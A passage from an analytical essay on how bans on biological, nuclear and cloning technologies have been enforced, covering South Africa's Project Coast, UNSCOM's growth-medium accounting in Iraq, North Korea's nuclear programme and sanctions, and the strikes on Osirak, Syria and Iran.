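In February 1990 President F.W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win any free election. The next month he ordered Project Coast to stop producing lethal agents, although work on tear gas and incapacitating drugs could continue. In January 1993, three days before South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the defence minister ordered the destruction of the incapacitating drugs. An official certificate states that they were destroyed on 27 January, but another military document records that the committee then decided to speed up the programme and in February set aside 6.6 million rand for chemicals from Croatia. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould, 2005) gives 1993 as the programme's end date, while *Verification and Transparency* (Rappert, Tandwa and Gould)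 gives 1995.

The United States and Britain protested privately to South Africa in 1993 and again in 1995, much as they had in Moscow. The military's surgeon general, Niel Knobel, testified that in 1993 the two governments wanted the programme closed before the ANC could inherit it. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission considered their motives unclear and noted that both had known about the programme. By 1995 they reportedly also feared that Basson was passing his knowledge to Libya, where he said he had worked as a consultant. The South African military rehired him that October, after a cabinet decision.

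The public learned the details largely because of a drugs arrest. In 1996 officials had told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, in a top-secret briefing, that the programme had been defensive. In January 1997 police arrested Basson with ecstasy, and investigators recovered four trunks of project documents, including the sales list, from an associate's home. The new government then asked the commission to hold its 1998 hearings behind closed doors, partly to protect relations with countries that might have helped the programme, but the commission refused.

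Prosecutors charged Basson on 64 counts, including murder and fraud. The judge dropped six before hearing the evidence, two of them because a 1989 amnesty covered security forces in Namibia. He acquitted Basson of the rest in April 2002. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that many critics of apartheid demanded an appeal before a less partisan judge. The hearings came 17 years after the programme's approval, and no other member of the convention ever took South Africa to the UN Security Council over the programme.

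### Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium

After the Gulf War the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and kept a trade embargo in place to make it comply. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), could inspect any site and demand any record, which nobody could do under the Biological Weapons Convention.

At first Iraq admitted only to some military research. In September 1991 inspectors visited Al Hakam, an isolated plant south-west of Baghdad, where the staff said they were making animal feed. The site had bunkers and heavy security, which was odd for a feed plant, but the inspectors could not prove it was anything else. They made more progress by examining Iraq's purchases.

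Bacteria need food, and laboratories grow them on a powder or broth called growth medium. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, most of it in 1988, and Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals. UNSCOM estimated that the country's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year:

- At 200 kilograms a year, 39 tonnes would last 195 years.
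- The powder keeps for about five years, so the hospitals could have used roughly one tonne before the rest spoiled.
- Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, which left 17 tonnes missing. That was 85 years' supply.

The packaging was suspicious too. Hospitals buy growth medium in containers of a kilogram or less because it deteriorates once opened, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 kilograms or more. Iraqi officials said that they had sent the missing medium to regional hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it in 1991, but they could not explain why those hospitals would have wanted so much. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably bought the material for biological weapons and used part of it, although no inspector had seen a weapon.

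On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Later that month Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraqi officials also led inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm and accused Kamel of hiding them. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in May and June 1996.

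Five weeks before Kamel defected, the inspectors forced Iraq to admit for the first time that it had made the agents. His defection, which people often credit with exposing the programme, led Iraq to disclose the weapons as well.

### The opposite mistake

Kamel also told UN officials in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its forbidden weapons, as Iraq itself claimed. Iraq said it had destroyed the biological ones in the summer of 1991, but it had done so in secret and kept few records. Inspectors later dug up fragments of bombs and warheads, but could not tell from them how much agent Iraq had made or what had happened to all of it.

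The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. New teams under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix arrived in November 2002. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had declared making about 8,500 litres of anthrax and had offered no convincing evidence of destroying it. He added that Iraq's latest declaration left out 650 kilograms of imported growth medium that Iraq had reported earlier. His teams carried out more than 700 inspections and found no sign of a revived programme.

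Comparing purchases with stocks, the method that had exposed Al Hakam, was much less useful in 2003. It can show that material is missing, but not whether Iraq hid it or poured it away. The 17 missing tonnes were strong evidence in 1995, when inspectors wanted to know whether Iraq had ever made biological weapons. By 2003 governments wanted to know whether Iraq still had them, and missing material was consistent with either answer.

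In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and that most parts of its programme were bigger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. They relied heavily on an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described germ factories mounted on lorries. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated the story to the Security Council in February 2003. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq in March, and Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up.

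The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in September 2004 that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agent. The group could not document that the destruction was complete. It found no direct evidence that Iraq had plans for a new biological programme, or was doing military work on one, after 1996, but it believed that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to make forbidden weapons again once sanctions ended.

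A 2005 addendum helps explain the lack of proof. Iraqi scientists had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and were too frightened to admit it, even to their own government. The regime therefore could not have declared accurately what had happened to the anthrax.

### Inspectors, defectors and records

Records did more than inspectors or defectors to expose both programmes. In Iraq's case, the crucial records belonged to foreign suppliers, so Baghdad could not alter or burn them. South Africa's were the programme's own papers, which survived because somebody had kept them in trunks. Investigators learned from these papers what the scientists had worked on and what they had handed over, which import records could not have shown, but the papers were found only after the programme had ended.

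Inspectors never visited Project Coast while it was running. They might not have learned much if they had, since a laboratory with a few dozen scientists leaves less to find than a plant that uses tonnes of growth medium. In Iraq, inspectors did very well at finding out what the government had made, but badly at confirming that it was gone. Even those results depended on Iraq having lost a war and being under an embargo, conditions that nobody could impose on a nuclear power such as Russia.

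Insiders knew the most, but their accounts were the hardest to judge. Western governments gave little weight to Kamel's correct claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, yet believed Curveball, who was lying. Later visits and a second defector had helped confirm Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat. No South African scientist came forward in a similar way during the 1980s. Those who testified in 1998 said the work had been divided so that each person saw only part of it, and some said they had stayed because they needed the job.

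### Whom the United States accuses now

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, accuses two countries of violating the convention and raises concerns about two more. The department uses "concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but has not determined whether one occurred.

Russia and North Korea are the alleged violators. The department judges that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and can now produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes. Its public evidence falls well short of establishing this. It cites Russia's incomplete account of the Soviet programme, its secrecy laws and the continuing renovation of the military institute at Sergiyev Posad, one of the three that foreigners have never entered. The secret annexes may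 contain better evidence. Russia denies having a programme, and its annual declarations to other members consistently report nothing new about its biodefence work. In 2024 the United States held no talks with Russia on the subject but imposed sanctions on Russian government bodies and companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

The department asserts that North Korea has a dedicated national programme, with capabilities dating back to at least the 1960s. Most of the published detail is about what North Korea could do, such as genetically engineer microbes or spread agents with sprayers. North Korea has filed only one declaration, in 1990, and reported nothing in it. In 2015, after an American analyst suggested that a pesticide plant could make anthrax, North Korea denied the charge and invited the whole US Congress to visit.

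The department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, including several years after it joined the convention in 1984, and says it lacks the information to tell whether China ever eliminated the programme. It is also concerned about recent toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. China denies ever having had biological weapons and says that it complies with the convention. The department worries that Iran could turn medical or defensive research to weapons if its leadership ordered it, but does not know whether the leadership wants to keep that option. Iran has said that it has no biodefence programme and has carried out only some defensive studies.

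American agencies wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had biological weapons, so readers have good reason to separate what the agencies conclude from what they can show. The finding on Russia is supported by proof of an earlier Soviet programme. The concerns about China and Iran rest largely on dual-use research, and the State Department admits it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted work from forbidden work.

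### Russia's accusations against the United States and Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It produced contracts with the US Defense Department, lists of dangerous microbes, papers on diseases carried by bats and migrating birds, and orders to destroy samples as the invasion began. It also cited an American patent for a drone that releases mosquitoes.

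The contracts were real and had not been secret. The United States said it had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities, under the same broad effort that had paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples so that shelling would not release them. Keeping pathogens is lawful, and none of Russia's documents showed anyone producing them in quantity or putting them into weapons. The patent showed that someone had thought of the device, but not that anyone had built it.

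Russia called a formal meeting of the convention's members, which ended in September 2022 without agreement. It then became the first state to use the convention's procedure for complaining to the Security Council. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. With no trusted body to examine the charge, Russia could keep repeating it. In the current talks Russia has proposed that members declare their military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

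### The talks on verification

In 2022, the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the group's mandate, which covers seven topics, including "compliance and verification", and allows the group to consider legally binding measures. The mandate also requires consensus, so a single government can block the result. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, procedural deadlock prevented the group from adopting a final report at the end of 2025.

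By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a new draft. That figure overstates their progress, because no government has to stand by the parts it has accepted if the whole text fails. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also caused difficulties by questioning the references to "legally-binding" verification. Trade may be the hardest subject. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes these transfer controls as still deeply contested after the August session.

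The draft would create another working group to discuss verification, but it would not send inspectors. Much of the argument has been over the group's agenda. In a United Nations transcript, a negotiator proposes that it cover forbidden activities, then agents and toxins "including quantities", and finally equipment and means of delivery. Quantities exposed Iraq's program, though they would have revealed little about Roodeplaat.

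The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to agree that week so that a conference of all members could adopt the report in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

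## Nuclear weapons: sanctions on North Korea, air strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

The main treaty on nuclear weapons, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), is only a partial ban, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. It lets five states keep the bomb because they had tested one before 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they did not violate the treaty by building theirs. North Korea is the only state that joined, announced its withdrawal and built a bomb. It is a lone pursuer only in that sense, since eight other states also have nuclear weapons.

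Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, explains in the magazine Asterisk that the treaty offered states something in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. The nuclear states promised to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline, and the others gained help with civilian nuclear power. Allowing civilian nuclear power makes verification difficult. A member may lawfully enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two possible fuels for a bomb, as long as the purpose is peaceful. It can therefore come very close to a weapon without breaking the rules. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally checked only the sites and materials that a state declared. The agency later drew up a stricter agreement, but it applies only in the 140 or so states that have accepted it.

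Many members think the nuclear states have not met their treaty obligations. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to close without an agreed final document, as SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) records.

### The plutonium discrepancy

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not allow inspections under the treaty until 1992. By then it had run a small reactor at Yongbyon for six years and had nearly finished a plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel. In its first declaration, in May 1992, it said it had extracted a small quantity of plutonium in 1990, according to an IAEA (1993) briefing to the Security Council.

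Inspectors could check that claim chemically. Extracting plutonium leaves traces of it in liquid waste. If the extracted plutonium and the waste come from the same batch of fuel, the plutonium in both should have the same mixture of isotopes, which are heavier and lighter forms of an element. In North Korea's samples, the mixtures did not match. Plutonium also slowly turns into americium after extraction, so chemists could estimate when the work was done, and their results pointed to several occasions instead of one. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports the agency's conclusion that North Korea appeared to have undeclared plutonium.

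In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea blamed one inconsistency on a possible error in the agency's calculations. It blamed another on its own scientists, who it said had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank. More waste samples could have settled the matter. American satellite images showed two structures of the kind that usually hold nuclear waste, neither of which North Korea had listed. According to a United Nations account, North Korea had planted trees and used other camouflage to hide them. It refused to let inspectors in, saying the buildings were military.

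In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, the procedure for visiting places a state has not declared. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported the country to the Security Council, which called on it to comply.

The inspectors found strong signs of cheating within months of arriving in North Korea, more than thirteen years before it tested a bomb. The Soviet biological programme, by contrast, ran for about eighteen years before a defector exposed it. Early discovery gave other governments plenty of time, but they had no agreed way to make North Korea open the buildings.

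### The 1994 freeze and the 2003 withdrawal

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In June 1993, one day before its notice would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it and began talks with the United States. The following May it hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it might have taken earlier.

The United States then planned an air strike on Yongbyon. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) says South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with President Clinton to call it off because a war would kill countless people. Kim took credit in his memoir for stopping the strike, but fourteen years later he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted it. He may have overstated his part, because the IAEA credits former President Jimmy Carter's visit to North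 Korea in June 1994 with defusing the crisis.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium plant. The United States agreed to arrange two modern reactors, less suited to making bomb material, and deliveries of heavy fuel oil in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. The agreement postponed the question of the missing plutonium, because North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors fully until key parts of the first new reactor were ready for delivery. As late as 2002, the builders expected those parts to be ready in mid-2005. Meanwhile, the IAEA held seventeen rounds of technical talks with North Korea and made no progress on the main issues.

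In the late 1990s North Korea secretly bought centrifuge technology from the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer. Centrifuges enrich uranium and so offer a second route to a bomb. They are also easier to hide than a reactor, which gives off a great deal of heat. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme. The collapse took less than three months:

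- In November the consortium building the new reactors suspended the oil deliveries.
- On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze.
- On 22 December it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out.
- On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, counting the notice it had already served in 1993.

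Treaty members have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that the US State Department was still listing North Korea's breaches of the NPT eighteen years later.

The Agreed Framework stopped North Korea's known production of plutonium for eight years. North Korea also never finished the two much larger reactors it had been building in 1994, which could have supplied material for many bombs a year. The freeze did not stop the enrichment work, but no later measure held the programme back as much. People often remember the agreement as a failure because North Korea cheated on it.

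### How outsiders detect a nuclear test

North Korea tested nuclear devices underground in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. An underground test leaves traces that outsiders can measure without entering the country. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations to detect them, although the 1996 treaty it is meant to verify has never come into force.

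An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Analysts locate the source by comparing when the waves reach each station. On 12 February 2013, according to CTBTO (2013), 94 seismic stations recorded an event of magnitude 4.9 close to the sites of North Korea's two earlier tests. Member states received the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the explosion.

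Seismic waves cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, because enough conventional explosive would shake the ground in the same way. For proof, the network looks for radioactive xenon, a gas produced when uranium or plutonium atoms split. Xenon reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock. In April 2013, 55 days after the test, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres away, detected two kinds, xenon-133 and xenon-131m. Half of any quantity of xenon-133 decays in about five days, while xenon-131m takes about twelve, so the ratio between them indicates how long ago they formed. The ratio at Takasaki indicated an event more than 50 days earlier. Wind models showed that the gas could have come from the test site, though analysts still had to consider whether a nuclear reactor had released it.

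Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, concluded that the gas must have escaped more than once. They could not tell from the gas whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium. Knowing this would have been valuable, because outsiders had a fair idea of how much plutonium North Korea could have made but much less idea of how much enriched uranium it had.

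Finding the gas depends heavily on luck. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* describes how a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon from the small first test in 2006, 7,500 kilometres away, when the network was only 60 per cent complete. The stations found none after the 2009 test or the 2017 test, which was by far the largest. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) gives a magnitude of 6.1 and a location accurate to within 6.7 kilometres. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so the waves were about sixteen times as large as in 2013. Under the organisation's own rule, an explosion counts as nuclear only once someone detects the radioactivity, so the 2017 test never formally qualified. Hardly anyone doubts that it was nuclear, since North Korea announced it and the explosion was enormous.

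The exact size of North Korea's September 2017 nuclear test is less certain. *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), from the Norwegian seismological observatory NORSAR, put it at 120 kilotons, eight times the Hiroshima bomb, based on a magnitude of 5.8. The CTBTO initially reported the same magnitude but later revised it to 6.1, which would mean a considerably bigger explosion.

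This is a far better detection system than anything available for biological weapons, but it detects a bomb only after a government has built one and set it off. North Korea was not trying to hide, and it announced its first test six days in advance.

### What the Security Council cut off

The Security Council responded to the tests, and to several missile launches, with a series of binding resolutions. The main ones were these:

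| Resolution | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | Bans on selling North Korea heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| 1874 | June 2009 | A ban on all its arms exports; a panel of experts to investigate breaches |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Limits on banking services and bulk cash that could help the weapons programmes |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Inspection of all cargo to and from the country; bans on several mineral exports |
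| 2321 | November 2016 | A cap on coal exports of about $400 million a year |
| 2371 | August 2017 | A complete ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 2017 | A ban on textile exports and most joint ventures; a cap on refined fuel imports |
| 2397 | December 2017 | A lower fuel cap of 500,000 barrels a year; a ban on importing machinery; an order to send North Korean workers home within two years |

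For the first ten years, the UN Security Council's sanctions mostly targeted weapons, banks and luxury goods. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned most of North Korea's exports, but the country had already carried out all six of its nuclear tests. The severe sanctions therefore came after the programme had largely succeeded.

North Korea evaded the sanctions. Its ships switched off their tracking transponders and sold coal or took on fuel from other vessels at sea. Some of its labourers stayed abroad on student or visitor visas, and its computer programmers took remote jobs with foreign companies under false names. The Security Council's panel of experts documented much of this but could only recommend action.

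China mattered most because it accounts for nearly all of North Korea's legal trade. The United States Studies Centre's *International efforts to end North Korea’s nuclear weapons program have failed* argues that sanctions never reached their full force because China and Russia, after voting for them, withdrew their support by the late 2010s and vetoed new ones. That may be right, though China had its own reason to be cautious, since a full embargo would have made North Korea's collapse more likely, and China feared that more than North Korea's nuclear weapons.

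On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep it, and China abstained. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was breaching the resolutions by buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions remain law, because lifting them would take a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. But the UN no longer has a team investigating breaches. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own in October 2024, without UN authority.

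Russia has since become North Korea's ally. The two signed a defence pact in June 2024, and SIPRI (2026) lists them together as one side of the war against Ukraine. According to NK News (2025), the US State Department believes cooperation under the pact could breach Russia's duties under the NPT. Russia voted for the sanctions as a permanent member of the Security Council, but it now has a strong interest in North Korea's ability to survive them.

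### Stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea also gets income from stealing cryptocurrency, which trade sanctions do little to prevent. The FBI publicly blamed it for the theft of more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on or about 29 October 2026 (Radcliffe 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking operation it calls TraderTraitor, which it had previously blamed for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

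Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, puts the sum at $6.3 billion and reports that investigators and companies froze about $3 billion of it. The thieves moved the rest through some 12,000 digital wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds, apparently with automated software. Some of the services they used said they had no central operator who could block a transaction. Suspected North Korean hacks caused more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 to 2026.

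The regime probably receives much less than it steals. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands its loot to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Even so, the unfrozen part of the Binance money, about $3.3 billion, equals eight years of coal exports at the limit the Security Council set in late 2016. American officials say such thefts pay for weapons. Nobody outside the regime can trace the money to weapons purchases, but a government with this much foreign currency can afford both weapons and imports.

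SIPRI estimates that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 30 more. President Trump put the number at 57 in August. A day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that it was generally thought to be 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). IANS's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Ahn later attributed this range to a private research institute. The estimates may differ partly because some count only finished warheads and others include those North Korea could make, since SIPRI's two figures add up to 90.

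### The states that never started

Sanctions have failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that they should not be judged by that case alone. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he finds that the threat of sanctions has deterred other states from starting nuclear programmes, though sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way.

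He begins with the late 1970s, when the US Congress passed laws that required sanctions on countries seeking the bomb. From then on, any government considering a programme had to expect them. Governments that relied on American trade, aid or protection had a lot to lose, so most of them never began. Those that went ahead were isolated regimes with too little to lose for either the threat or the sanctions themselves to have much effect. As with bans in general, the record of sanctions therefore leaves out the states that the threat deterred, because sanctions are imposed only where it has failed.

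Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both faced dangerous neighbours and began nuclear programmes, but gave them up under American pressure. The overall pattern fits too. According to Brown University's profile of Miller, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

The effect of sanctions is hard to isolate, however, because countries exporting nuclear technology also agreed in the mid-1970s to restrict sales. Julia Macdonald points this out in a set of reviews of the book in which Miller developed the argument (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also wanted to keep the bomb from spreading and restrained its own allies. Coe also doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than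 sanctions, because a reward for giving up a programme should change a government's calculation just as a penalty does.

These objections weaken the claim that American sanctions were the main deterrent, but they don't remove the selection effect. Miller's best evidence is that states more dependent on the United States were less likely to start, which tighter export controls worldwide would not obviously explain. But his data stop in 2000, when few countries could turn elsewhere for trade and protection. A government that thought China or Russia would help it through an embargo might be harder to deter. Russia's veto may therefore do more damage by leading other governments to expect such help than by helping North Korea.

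### The argument for force

Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, note that by most theories North Korea should have failed to get nuclear weapons. It was poor, its ruler ran it as a personal domain, and it faced the threat of a preventive attack. 38 North's simple explanation is that the attack never came. Israel was willing to risk war to stop Iraq, Syria and Iran, while three South Korean presidents in a row refused to consider doing the same.

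38 North concedes that South Korea had more to fear, since nearly all of it is within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles. The comparison also assumes that Israel's strikes stopped the three programmes. Whether they did matters beyond nuclear weapons, because some people now propose attacking data centres for similar reasons. The evidence differs for each country.

### Osirak, 1981

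On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The reactor had not yet started operating. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq's scientists survived, as did about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that France had already delivered as fuel.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike set off the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. In her account, Iraq's leaders were interested in a bomb before the strike but had not organised a programme to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been there to notice any attempt. Three months after the strike, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention and put him to work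 on enriching uranium in secret. Over the next ten years, the programme grew to employ thousands of people.

Defenders of Israel's strike reply that Saddam Hussein wanted the bomb all along and that the strike forced him onto a slower and more expensive path. Both claims may be true, and Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enrichment was technically harder than using a reactor. There is good evidence that the strike made Iraq's effort larger and more secret, but nobody can show when Iraq would have had a weapon if Osirak had survived.

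The secrecy worked well. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha during the 1980s to check the declared uranium, while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work in other buildings on the same site. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying away huge magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

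Iraq had not yet made enough enriched uranium for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash effort to use its French and Soviet reactor fuel instead, but the war interrupted that effort. Defeat and intrusive inspections ended Iraq's nuclear and biological weapons programmes. The strike on Osirak is therefore weak evidence that a single air strike can stop a determined government.

### The Syrian reactor, 2007

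On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The United States said in April 2008 that it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built in secret with North Korean help and similar to North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon. If so, North Korea had been helping another country get a bomb while under UN sanctions for its own. Syria said the building was an ordinary military site.

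Israel did not claim responsibility for the strike for more than ten years. 38 North explains that Israel stayed silent deliberately, to give Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a way to avoid retaliating. Assad did not retaliate, but he did not admit anything either. Syrian workers cleared the wreckage and built over the site before inspectors could see it.

The IAEA visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. It never found the fuel, although a reactor of this design needs tens of tonnes of it. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors take samples at related sites, and in 2025 the agency reported uranium particles at one of them.

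The strike on Syria is the clearest success of the three, since there is no public evidence that Syria tried again. It was also the easiest case, because Syria's known programme depended on one reactor and on foreign expertise, and the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding almost impossible. The strike made it harder to find out what Syria had done, and inspectors were still collecting evidence eighteen years later.

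### Iran since June 2025

Iran had a much larger programme, with its own scientists, uranium and centrifuge factories. It was a member of the NPT but had hidden parts of its nuclear work. In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, it accepted tight limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. Bugos and Masterson report that the State Department thought Iran most likely exceeded them in stages to gain bargaining power. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer.

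Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers later struck the deeply buried nuclear plants. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

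The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location. By the agency's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms would be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stockpile could supply about ten. It would fit in a few dozen cylinders that could be moved by lorry. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent is most of the work of reaching 90, so a small hidden plant could do the rest.

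Iran may have an enrichment plant that the IAEA has not inspected. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that the attackers bombed.

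Inspectors normally track a stock like Iran's with seals, cameras and repeated measurements. After a gap in that record, they can't simply resume, because material could have been moved anywhere in the meantime. Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. In the three months before the IAEA board met in November 2026, they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

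The strikes almost certainly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale. They also left other governments knowing less about the programme, and may have given Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb. North Korea has dozens of warheads, and according to 38 North, a strike on it now would almost certainly bring a nuclear response. The essay leaves open whether Israel has prevented an Iranian bomb or only delayed one.

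At the November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran cites security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The security argument is self-serving but has some force, because the bombing began the day after Iran declared the Isfahan plant.

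## Human cloning since 1997: a ban no state is known to have broken

Scientists have known how to clone human embryos since 2013, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned child, and no government has had to threaten or bomb another to prevent it. Because no state is known to have pursued human cloning alone, the case can't show how other states would respond to one that did. It can help show whether a ban holds only because few people want what it forbids.

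### Nuclear transfer

Almost every cell in the body carries a full set of genes in its nucleus, but a skin cell uses only the ones that skin needs. An egg can partly reset such a nucleus, so that a whole new animal grows from it. The technique that exploits this is called nuclear transfer:

1. Researchers take an unfertilised egg and remove its nucleus.
2. They place a cell from the animal they want to copy against the emptied egg and fuse the two, often with a pulse of electricity.
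3. The pulse, or a chemical, makes the egg start dividing as though a sperm had fertilised it.
4. After about a week, if all goes well, it has become a hollow ball of around 100 cells.

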